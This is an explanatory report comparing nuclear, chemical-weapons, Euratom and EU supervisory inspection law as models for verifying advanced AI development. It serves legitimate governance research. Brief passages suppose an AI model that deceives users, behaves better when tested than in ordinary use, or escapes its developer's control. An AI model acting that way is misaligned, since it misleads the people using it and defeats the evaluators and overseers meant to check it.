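The NPT does not require the United States or China to accept safeguards. Article III.1, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, places that duty on each "Nonnuclear-weapon State Party". The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five never promised not to build nuclear weapons, which is the promise that safeguards exist to verify.

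All five nuclear-weapon states have nevertheless let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants under *voluntary offers*. President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer in 1967, partly because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The resulting agreement, in force since 1980, excludes facilities of direct national security significance, and the United States can remove a plant from the list of those open to inspection. China's 1989 agreement covers only the facilities that China designates. Under the foreword to the Additional Protocol, each nuclear-weapon state likewise identifies the measures it is willing to accept.

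On these terms, Washington could leave the developer in California off the list and easily justify it on national security grounds, since the US government already treats advanced AI as a national security matter. An AI treaty would not have to copy this exemption, which comes from the NPT's bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons, not from how inspections work. The Chemical Weapons Convention subjects the United States and China to the same inspection rules as every other member. But as the Johnson offer shows, commercial rivals notice who escapes inspection, and a French or Emirati AI company would have the same complaint as the German nuclear industry did.

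### North Korea and Iran refuse

North Korea tested the power of special inspection in 1993. Its safeguards agreement had taken effect the year before, and it had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold the waste. In February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

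The Board then used its strongest power. On 25 February it declared access "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Inspectors never got into the two sites. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

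The agency's measurements exposed North Korea's false declaration, and other governments learned from the country's refusal that it probably had something to hide. But only a bargain with the United States slowed the programme down.

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and that the United States soon joined in. Later that month, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation under a law passed by its parliament, citing the agency's failure to condemn the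 attacks. ABNA's *Grossi* reports that, according to Iran's foreign ministry, this law requires the government to coordinate its decision on every inspection request with the Supreme National Security Council. National law can therefore also be used to keep inspectors out.

Iran let inspectors return to some plants. Graham and Murphy (2026), in *Standoff with Iran over inspections cannot go on forever, IAEA chief says*, reported in January that inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that escaped the bombing, but none of the three main sites that were bombed. Iran had also not filed a report on what happened to its enriched uranium. Paragraph 68 of the model agreement requires a state to file a special report "without delay" if it believes it may have lost nuclear material.

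Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that the military strikes have made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States reply that the agency sees no technical or safety obstacle, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, Iran cannot use the parliamentary law to justify failing to carry out the agreement.

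The bombing strengthens Iran's case for limiting inspections, but not for refusing them altogether. When "unusual circumstances" call for tighter limits on access, paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement requires the state and the agency to work out promptly how inspectors can still do their job. Iran and the IAEA reached such an arrangement in Cairo in September 2025. According to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*, Iran declared it void after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions.

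A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that promised IAEA supervision of Iran's nuclear material, and the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, predicted that inspections would follow (The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). Inspections did not follow, and on 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Statute had required that report since the finding of June 2025, but even a mandatory step depends on governments being willing to take it, and the Board had put this one off for more than a year to leave room for diplomacy.

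The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any sanctions. In 2006, when the Council was less divided, it ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

As of late November 2026, the bombed sites remain closed to inspectors. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said on 15 November that Iran would not allow access until the war had ended for good and its conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Three days later, Grossi said that the agency does not know where Iran's nuclear material is or what has happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. The missing stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of the fissile isotope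 uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so this would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further.

Iran can also legally leave the NPT by giving three months' notice, and under paragraph 26 of the model agreement, safeguards last only as long as a state remains a party to the treaty. In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

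Such refusals are rare. Grossi told the Security Council that in 2025 inspectors worked at more than 1,400 facilities and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Most governments cooperate because they have nothing to hide and want others to believe it. Most developers would probably cooperate with an AI agency too. But the agency would most need to inspect the few that refused, and for that it would need a government willing to force them.

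### Counting chips and judging models

The IAEA can detect missing uranium by checking inventories, because taking 25 kg leaves 25 kg less in the store. Stocktaking would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original unchanged. Chips are more like uranium in that inspectors can count them.

They could also try to account for what the chips do. Inspectors would calculate how many operations a data centre could have performed in a month, subtract the training runs and other work that the developer declared, and investigate the remainder. The margin of error matters here too. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of these, the other 1% would be enough for a training run 26 times the size at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

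*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and looks for an equivalent of each in AI development and computing. It rates them on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon they could be introduced. It takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI.

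A public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System is the most feasible of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail. The IAEA's system collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission, using patent filings, model releases and shipping records for chips.

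Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting. Some states already send the IAEA trade data they do not have to disclose, and AI developers publish *system cards*, documents describing a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Developers could add incident reports and the findings of outside auditors. Krawec gives a low rating to the third tool, a compulsory inventory. A nuclear plant must list all its material by type, quantity and location, and a data centre could likewise list its chips, memory and networking equipment confidentially. But that would require an authority with the power to demand the list.

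The tools that transfer most easily are therefore those that need no legal power, so they are little help to an agency facing an unwilling developer. The ratings also measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal about a model. Krawec's more useful finding may be about the IAEA's method, which is to compare what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what outside sources report, so that a false statement has to survive several checks. An AI agency could likewise compare a declared training run with the data centre's electricity use, or a system card with incidents reported by customers.

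Verifying that a developer had declared all its chips and trained a model within the agreed limits would not show whether the model was aligned. IAEA inspectors don't need to know what a plant's owner intends, because if all the uranium is in the store, none of it is in a bomb. A model that met every limit could still deceive its users. To judge that, inspectors would have to agree on what counts as unacceptable behaviour and then test for it, and the model might behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

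Managed access would also be harder to arrange for AI. At an enrichment plant, the operator can cover its secret centrifuge designs while inspectors measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. In an AI company, the weights are both the main trade secret and the thing that needs checking. Inspectors could test a model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy, much as paragraph 8 lets IAEA inspectors examine sensitive designs on site, but they would have to trust that the computers were running the model they had asked for.

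Even short notice of an inspection may be too long for AI, because a developer could delete an embarrassing test record in seconds. A nuclear plant owner gains little from 24 hours' warning, since enriched uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later. An AI agency would probably need to have inspectors or instruments in place before a training run began, and to keep copies of the logs beyond the developer's control.

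## How do treaty inspectors get into private premises?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best available test of the indirect route, because private companies own most of the factories it covers. The treaty, in force since 1997 with 193 members, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients are also used to make pesticides, plastics or ink, so the drafters consulted the chemical industry about what inspections its members could tolerate. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

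Most of the inspectors' visits to industry are *routine inspections* to check that a declared plant makes what its owner reported. A *challenge inspection* investigates suspected cheating and can take place anywhere, including at undeclared sites. An AI agency worried about one company's training run would want something like a challenge inspection.

### The clock of a challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may request an inspection of any site under another member's control, and the accused state must permit it. Only a member state can start this process, because the OPCW's own staff cannot open an investigation, as the Director-General told its Executive Council in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

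The Executive Council, which has 41 members, can block a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It has only 12 hours to do so, and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The United States would therefore need 31 other governments to vote with it to block an inspection under this treaty, whereas it could block one alone under the MIRI draft.

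Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable for an undeclared site:

| Hours after inspectors reach the country | Latest time for each step |
| --- | --- |
| −12 | The OPCW tells the accused state which site it will inspect |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the proposed perimeter or suggests a larger one |
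| 36 | The state delivers the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | The inspectors get inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

An uncooperative state can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after it learns where they are going. Most of that time is spent negotiating the perimeter, and if the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours, the state's version is used. Access to declared sites is much faster, because inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country and the briefing before they enter can last at most three hours. This faster access is a good reason for an AI treaty to make companies declare their data centres in advance.

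While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles, but they can't check people leaving on foot or in their own cars. These rules make sense for physical evidence such as a tank of nerve agent, but an AI developer could send model weights out over a network or delete its logs without moving anything through an exit.

Managed access would cause more trouble. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant to the accusation. It must also allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may not use those rules to conceal a violation. A chemical inspector can still take a sample from a pipe when the computers are logged off, but an AI inspector would have nothing left to examine, so an AI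 treaty would need a different list of protective measures.

No one knows how well this system works, because no state seems ever to have requested a challenge inspection. None had by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have used less confrontational procedures instead. Britain and Germany, for instance, asked the OPCW for technical help after nerve agent poisonings.

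The accuser has several reasons to hesitate. It must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and should pay some of the costs. Five days may also be enough for a guilty state to remove the evidence. In November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine, but as a next step it proposed that the OPCW identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

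The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but only if inspectors are ready to go. In 2026, members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the OPCW's budget. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), the Director-General asked every division to pause operational activities from that date.

### At the factory gate in the United States

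The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the US government but not private factory owners, who only have to obey American law. Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998, about eighteen months after the treaty took effect, and the State Department's penalty rules followed in December 1999. An AI agency could face a similar delay if a government joins a treaty before it has the legal power to carry it out.

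For a routine inspection, the government must give the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. Section 6724 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code opens records, processes and vehicles to the inspectors. It excludes personnel data, research data and several other categories unless the Convention requires them. A similar exclusion in an AI law could cover training logs and most of the test records, so the AI treaty would have to name those records for inspectors to see them.

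Under the Act, an FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. This presumably reassures owners that a treaty visit will not turn into a search for other offences. The Act also forbids anyone to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. A similar rule for AI would keep copies of model weights in the country, so foreign inspectors would have to test them there.

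The government must first ask the owner's permission, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason" under section 6725 of the U.S. Code. If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant from a judge, who normally hears only the government's side. The type of warrant depends on the inspection.

An *administrative warrant* is enough for a routine visit. The government swears that the treaty is in force, that the plant is subject to inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure, which for some plants is a random draw. It does not have to suspect the owner of anything. If the paperwork is in order, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. But for many plants, the government must also show that there has been at most one earlier inspection that year, and inspections of plants in the less sensitive categories may not exceed 20 a year nationwide. An AI agency could not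 work within such limits if a model's abilities changed every few weeks.

A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, so the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the Act. The accusing country may not want to show its intelligence to an American judge, and without that intelligence the judge may not issue a warrant. Challenge inspections, which are designed for suspected cheating, are therefore harder to carry out against an unwilling company than routine inspections.

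The problem would be worse for AI. In the example of the California developer, the agency suspects that a model is escaping its developer's control, but that is not evidence that the developer has committed a crime. A judge applying the 1998 Act's standard would have to refuse the warrant unless Congress had already outlawed some conduct related to the run, such as failing to report signs of lost control.

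Once a judge issues a warrant, the owner effectively loses the right to refuse. Willful refusal can bring up to a year in prison. It can also bring a civil penalty, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* set at up to $48,119 a day as of August 2026. A leading developer could easily pay that for a year, since the total would be at most $17.6 million, roughly the price of 560 H100 chips in 2025. A court order would be harder to ignore, because managers who disobey one can be jailed for contempt. Section 6762 of the U.S. Code lets federal courts compel any action the Act or the Convention requires. An AI law would need to give courts the same power, because inspectors may need the company's engineers to load and run a model.

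Section 6727 also allows the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception. It allows a state to take measures to protect national security during an inspection, but the state must still permit the inspection. A presidential refusal could therefore comply with American law but breach the treaty. A president could readily refuse an inspection of a leading AI developer on the same ground.

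### Who pays when secrets leak?

Companies worry that inspectors will steal their trade secrets, so Congress made the United States liable for such losses. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation for taking them. The 1998 Act extends this to takings by OPCW staff. Under section 6713 of the U.S. Code, an owner can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims if an inspector takes or discloses its secrets without authorisation. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from lawsuits.

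The owner must give a year's notice before suing, during which American diplomats seek redress. In court, the owner has to present enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector took or revealed the information. The government must then disprove the claim. The judge considers, among other things, how valuable the information was, whether others could already get it, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

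The United States then tries to recover the money. It must impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose actions made it liable, and on foreign companies that knowingly helped the inspector disclose secrets. Governments that knowingly helped face sanctions for at least five years, although the President can waive these. A leak can also bring five years in prison under section 6744, but inspectors are immune from prosecution unless the Director-General waives their immunity.

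These rules would partly protect an AI developer. A company might not learn that someone had copied its weights until a rival released a suspiciously similar model. Even then, the rival could have trained on the original model's published answers or bought the weights from an employee. Shifting the burden of proof helps only a company that can get past the first stage.

The sums could also be far larger than in the chemical industry. If a foreign inspector's actions led to the theft of weights worth several billion dollars, American taxpayers would owe that amount. Congress might accept the risk, but it would probably insist that the weights never leave the developer's building.

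### Nuclear sites, Britain and Australia

Congress wrote a simpler procedure in 2006 for the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Under section 8123 of the U.S. Code, the owner may again refuse without a reason, but an administrative warrant is always enough for entry. The government can justify the warrant with either a neutral selection plan or specific evidence that a required report is wrong or incomplete. The second ground would suit an AI agency, which could seek a warrant because a data centre's electricity use did not match the developer's declared training runs, without showing that anyone had committed a crime.

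When the IAEA visits at two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress left the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional.

Under section 25 of Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a minister can give inspectors the rights of entry in the Verification Annex by issuing a written authorisation, without a judge's approval. The police may help the inspectors, and nobody can challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. Under a similar law for AI, a developer in London would have to let inspectors in before it could go to court, while a competitor in California could refuse entry until the inspectors had a warrant. The British minister is not obliged to issue an authorisation, however, so a government could protect a favoured company by not issuing one.

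Australia's 1994 Act keeps warrants but lets officials get them by telephone (Australian Government (1994)). This may be the most useful of these ideas for an AI agency, because a judge could approve a warrant by the time inspectors reach the data centre.

### When can inspectors enter without a warrant?

The American warrant rules come from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. A treaty cannot remove that protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that constitutional rights prevail over international agreements. The protection still applies when the inspectors are foreign if American officials obtain their entry and escort them inside.

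The leading case on business inspections in the United States is *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, Bill Barlow refused to let a federal workplace safety inspector into the staff-only area of his plumbing and electrical firm, because nobody had complained and the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the inspector needed one. The government had argued that waiting for a warrant would give employers time to hide violations. The Court answered that inspectors could get a warrant without telling the owner and come back unannounced.

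The warrant the Court had in mind is easy to obtain. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA*, an inspector need only show that the business was chosen under a reasonable general plan or that a certain time has passed since its last inspection. The plan in an AI law could be as simple as inspecting every training run above a set number of FLOP.

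The U.S. Supreme Court left an exception for "closely regulated" industries, such as liquor and firearms, whose owners know when they enter the business that officials will supervise them closely. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) added mining and upheld warrantless safety inspections of quarries. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended the exception to junkyards. Police had searched Joseph Burger's Brooklyn yard after he admitted having no licence or record of his cars, and they had found stolen vehicles.

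*Burger* also set conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to serve that interest. The statute must also serve some of a warrant's functions by letting owners know what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

The Court has since become more cautious. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before complying. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the Court had recognised only the four closely regulated industries above, and that hotels pose no comparable danger to the public. Needing a licence and following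 ordinary health and tax rules did not make hotels a closely regulated industry.

### Could AI count as closely regulated?

The best precedent for an AI agency is a remark in *Dewey*. A quarry company had argued that the exception required a long history of regulation. The Court replied that this would be absurd, because new industries with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, could then never qualify. A government lawyer could say the same of advanced AI. *Burger* also helps, since junkyards don't have an especially long history of regulation and New York's inspection law was only a few years old. Surprise also matters more than it did in Barlow's case, because a developer can delete a log faster than Barlow could repair a dangerous machine.

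Nuclear power already had a detailed licensing system, but American AI developers do not need a federal licence to train a model, and the commitments they signed at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary. They can fairly say that they never agreed to be closely regulated. They can also point out that most AI systems are about as dangerous as hotels, and that inspectors who obtained a warrant in secret could still arrive unannounced.

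A court today would therefore almost certainly require a warrant. That could change if Congress licensed only the largest training runs, wrote detailed safety rules for them, and specified when inspectors would come and what they could examine. Even then, the exception might not cover everything in the building. In *Barlow's*, the Court explained the liquor and gun cases on the ground that the owner had a weak claim to privacy in the business's stock. Chips and model weights resemble stock, but the exception might not reach employees' messages, which do not.

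Officials can often demand weights and logs without entering the premises, which reduces the legal problem. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to require corporate records if the request is within their authority, reasonably specific and relevant. Under *Patel*, the company must have a chance to object before it complies. The Court suggested in *Patel* that police could guard a hotel register until a hearing to prevent tampering. A judge could similarly order a developer to preserve its logs, although someone would need to check that it had done so.

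Internal messages may contain the most revealing evidence, such as a warning that a manager ignored, but they are mixed with legal advice, medical information and gossip. A demand for all of them could be challenged as too broad. Inspectors would do better to request messages about a specific model over a stated period, and to have someone outside the inspection remove private and legally privileged material before they read them.

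### Can inspectors leave a monitor behind?

An administrative warrant under the 1998 Act states when the inspection starts and when it must end, so it does not fit a sensor that stays in a data centre for years. Attaching such a sensor to a company's servers without permission would probably count as a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and used it to follow him.

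Lower courts have disagreed about electronic monitoring of businesses. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld devices that automatically record truckers' driving hours and locations, because trucking was closely regulated. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down a rule requiring GPS trackers on charter fishing boats. The New Orleans court relied largely on administrative law, but it also had serious Fourth Amendment doubts and was unconvinced that the exception for closely regulated industries applied. For now, AI developers are probably more like the charter boat operators than the truckers, so the exception may not cover them.

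Measuring electricity use might be easier to defend. In 2018 the Chicago court held that a city's smart meters searched people's homes by recording their electricity use every fifteen minutes, but it found the search reasonable because the city used the readings to run its power supply rather than to prosecute anyone. An AI agency could not rely on that reasoning if it planned to use the readings as evidence against a developer. But a company is entitled to less privacy than a household, and a building's total electricity use reveals no messages or model weights.

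The safest arrangement would be a licence for large training runs, with monitoring as one of its published conditions. Congress deliberately avoided that kind of bargain in the chemical weapons law, where section 6712 forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right for purposes related to the Convention in return for a federal contract or benefit. If Congress copied that clause into an AI law, developers would have a strong argument that a licence could not make them give up their right to insist on a warrant.

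## Which international bodies can already give orders directly to companies?

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has inspection powers worded almost identically to those in the IAEA's Statute, but it can use them on a private company without first negotiating an agreement with that company's government. Euratom shares the European Union's members and institutions, so its inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has similar powers in competition law, and two other European bodies have them in finance. All of these bodies act directly on companies, although each still relies on national governments at some point.

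### Euratom's inspectors

Six countries founded Euratom in 1957, when the United States was the main supplier of nuclear fuel. Washington wanted to track the fuel it exported and make sure nobody used it for weapons. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, explains that a European inspection system spared the six having to admit American inspectors. It also reassured West Germany's neighbours that the country could not secretly build a bomb.

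The Euratom treaty places duties on the operators of nuclear plants themselves. Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs an installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the European Commission. The Commission must also approve the methods for reprocessing used fuel. Article 79 requires operators to keep records of their nuclear material. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, points out in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that governments have no right to intervene in this reporting.

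Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives inspectors the same access to places, data and staff as the IAEA's Statute does. The Commission consults a country's government once about each inspector, before that inspector's first assignment there. The treaty does not require advance notice of inspections, and Euratom carried out 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 with either no notice or at most 48 hours' notice.

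If a company refuses entry, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. An AI agency would probably need the emergency procedure most of the time, because a company could wipe its servers within three days.

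Euratom also inspects civil plants in France, which as a nuclear-weapon state accepts IAEA inspections only by choice. The main exception is material set aside for defence. Governments would surely demand a similar exception from an AI agency, and it would be harder to limit because a developer may sell the same model to an army and to the public, whereas a country can store its military uranium in a separate building.

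Article 83 lets the Commission punish a company that breaks the safeguards rules. In increasing order of severity, it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. It cannot impose a fine. Taking the material would have much the same effect as a pause order, because a plant cannot run without fuel. Under Article 86, Euratom formally owns the fissile material in its members' civil plants, while the companies have an unlimited right to use it. An AI agency would be in a comparable position only if it leased developers the chips they use.

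### The uranium in the empty containers

The Commission's published decisions include only one case in which it put a company under administration. On 8 May 1990, workers at the Advanced Nuclear Fuels plant in Lingen, Germany, moved a pallet carrying two transport containers so they could take out one of the four boxes of uranium inside. Someone then left the pallet outdoors near the store for empty containers and forgot about it, with about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium still in the other three boxes.

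Three days later, another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for the parent company in the United States. He saw radiation labels on the two containers from the pallet, assumed they were empty too, and relabelled them as empty. An ordinary lorry took them to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. On 15 May a routine radiation check at the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington, revealed the uranium. The Lingen plant, which had not noticed that the uranium was missing, informed the Commission the next day.

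The Commission held a hearing in July and ruled in its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990*. It accepted that nobody had intended to divert the uranium. But the company had exported it without notice and kept inaccurate records, which made it impossible for the Commission to do its job. The Commission considered a warning too mild and put the company under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only.

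The administrators could enter every office, read every document and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff. They were to check the company's internal rules, rewrite them if necessary, and supervise how staff applied them. But Article 83 requires the Commission and the government to choose the administrators together. Germany agreed by letter on 15 August, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) named three men to serve from 21 August to 21 December. A government that wanted to protect its company could have blocked the sanction by rejecting every name.

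The company sued in October. Most EU decisions stay in force while a court considers a challenge, but under Article 83(2) an appeal against a safeguards sanction suspends it unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The Court of Justice granted this only on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end, even though the company had not objected to the administrators staying (*Order of the Court*, 1990). Under the same rule, a developer that did object could continue a training run for two months or more just by suing, so an AI treaty should not apply this rule to pause orders.

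The Court gave its final judgment in Case C-308/90 on 21 January 1993. The company argued that an accident was not a serious breach, that the uranium had never left the control of the company and its parent, and that the Commission could not punish a breach that was already over. According to Södersten, the Court replied that the company had failed to notify the Commission, even if by mistake, and that Article 83 does not distinguish between current and past breaches. The Court also rejected the company's argument that the sanction was disproportionate. An AI agency with similar rules could act against a developer for failing to report an incident without having to prove bad intent or a continuing danger.

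The European Commission was more lenient in a case that looks worse in some respects. For months after inspectors complained, the UK Atomic Energy Authority kept moving uranium at Dounreay in Scotland without recording it. The *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* imposed only a warning, partly because the operator had shut down the plant on its own initiative and could not repeat the failures while it was closed. A developer that voluntarily stopped a suspicious training run could make the same argument.

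The European Commission's sanctions under Euratom are usually warnings. Mildenstein lists eight sanction decisions between 1990 and 2006, seven of them warnings, and *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) added another, against a Portuguese research centre without reliable accounts of its nuclear material. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, notes that the Commission has detected no major diversion since 1958 and credits the Commission's powers. Kilb worked for Euratom, and the claim is hard to test because few European plant owners had any reason to divert uranium.

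### Searches and fines in competition law

Kilb considers these powers comparable only to the Commission's powers in competition law, which come from Regulation 1/2003 and apply to any company that does business in the EU. Under Article 18 the Commission can order a company to supply information, and under Article 20 it can order an inspection, usually without warning. Its officials may enter offices, copy records in any form, seal rooms and question staff about facts or documents, subject to a limited protection against self-incrimination. Unlike Euratom's inspectors, they need to suspect a breach before they inspect.

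A company that obstructs them risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it complies. For a developer with sales of €10 billion a year, that could reach about €1.4 million a day, roughly thirty times the maximum under the American chemical weapons law. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. Inspectors would face much the same problem if an AI developer deleted its training logs.

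The fine for breaking competition law itself can reach 10% of annual turnover, and under Article 7 the Commission can order the company to stop. Article 8 allows a temporary order during an investigation, which is the nearest equivalent to a pause order based on suspicion. The Commission must show urgency, a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, and a breach that appears likely at first sight. In October 2019 it gave Broadcom, a Californian chip company, 30 days to stop applying contract terms that encouraged customers to buy only from it. This was the first such order in 18 years. It came almost four months after the formal investigation began, and an AI agency would need to act much faster than that.

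The Commission has no police of its own, so if a company refuses entry, inspectors need help from the national authorities, and often a warrant from a national judge. In January 1987, the German chemical company Hoechst turned away inspectors who were looking for evidence of a plastics cartel. A Frankfurt judge at first denied a warrant because the application contained no evidence, and the inspectors did not get in until April.

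In *Roquette Frères* (C-94/00), the Court of Justice set out how much a national judge may examine. A judge in Lille had authorised a search of a French starch company in 1998. The company let the inspectors in but appealed, arguing that the judge had seen no evidence against it. In 2002 the Court held that a national judge may check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. The Commission must explain what it suspects and why it has reasonable grounds, but it does not have to hand over its file. The national judge cannot decide that the inspection is unnecessary, because only the EU's courts may review that.

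Article 20(8) of Regulation 1/2003 now contains most of these rules. Under American law, a government may have to show its intelligence to a judge to get a warrant for a challenge inspection. The EU rules would largely solve that problem, but they apply only in the EU. The Commission could search the Californian developer's Dublin office and base a fine on its worldwide sales, but its inspectors could not enter the data centre in California. The Commission's newer powers over AI developers have the same territorial limit.

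### Supervisors for banks and rating agencies

The European Central Bank (ECB) monitors companies continuously, whereas competition officials usually step in after they suspect a problem. Since November 2014, the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, generally those with assets above €30 billion. There are a little over a hundred of these banks, and they pay for the supervision through fees.

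Under Regulation 1024/2013, the ECB can demand records, inspect offices and impose fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. Article 16 lets it restrict a bank's business, make it give up activities that are too risky, or remove its directors. The ECB can use these powers before a bank breaks any rule if it has evidence that the bank is likely to do so within 12 months. It can also withdraw the licence of any bank in the euro area. Of all existing powers over private companies, these may be the closest to what an AI agency would want, since it would also hope to act before harm occurred.

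Banks cannot choose a friendlier national supervisor over the ECB. L-Bank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, argued that its business was so safe that German officials should supervise it instead. The Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2019. National officials still do much of the daily work, in joint teams with ECB staff. When the ECB needs a power that exists only in national law, Article 9 lets it instruct the national authority to use that power, which is a version of the indirect route.

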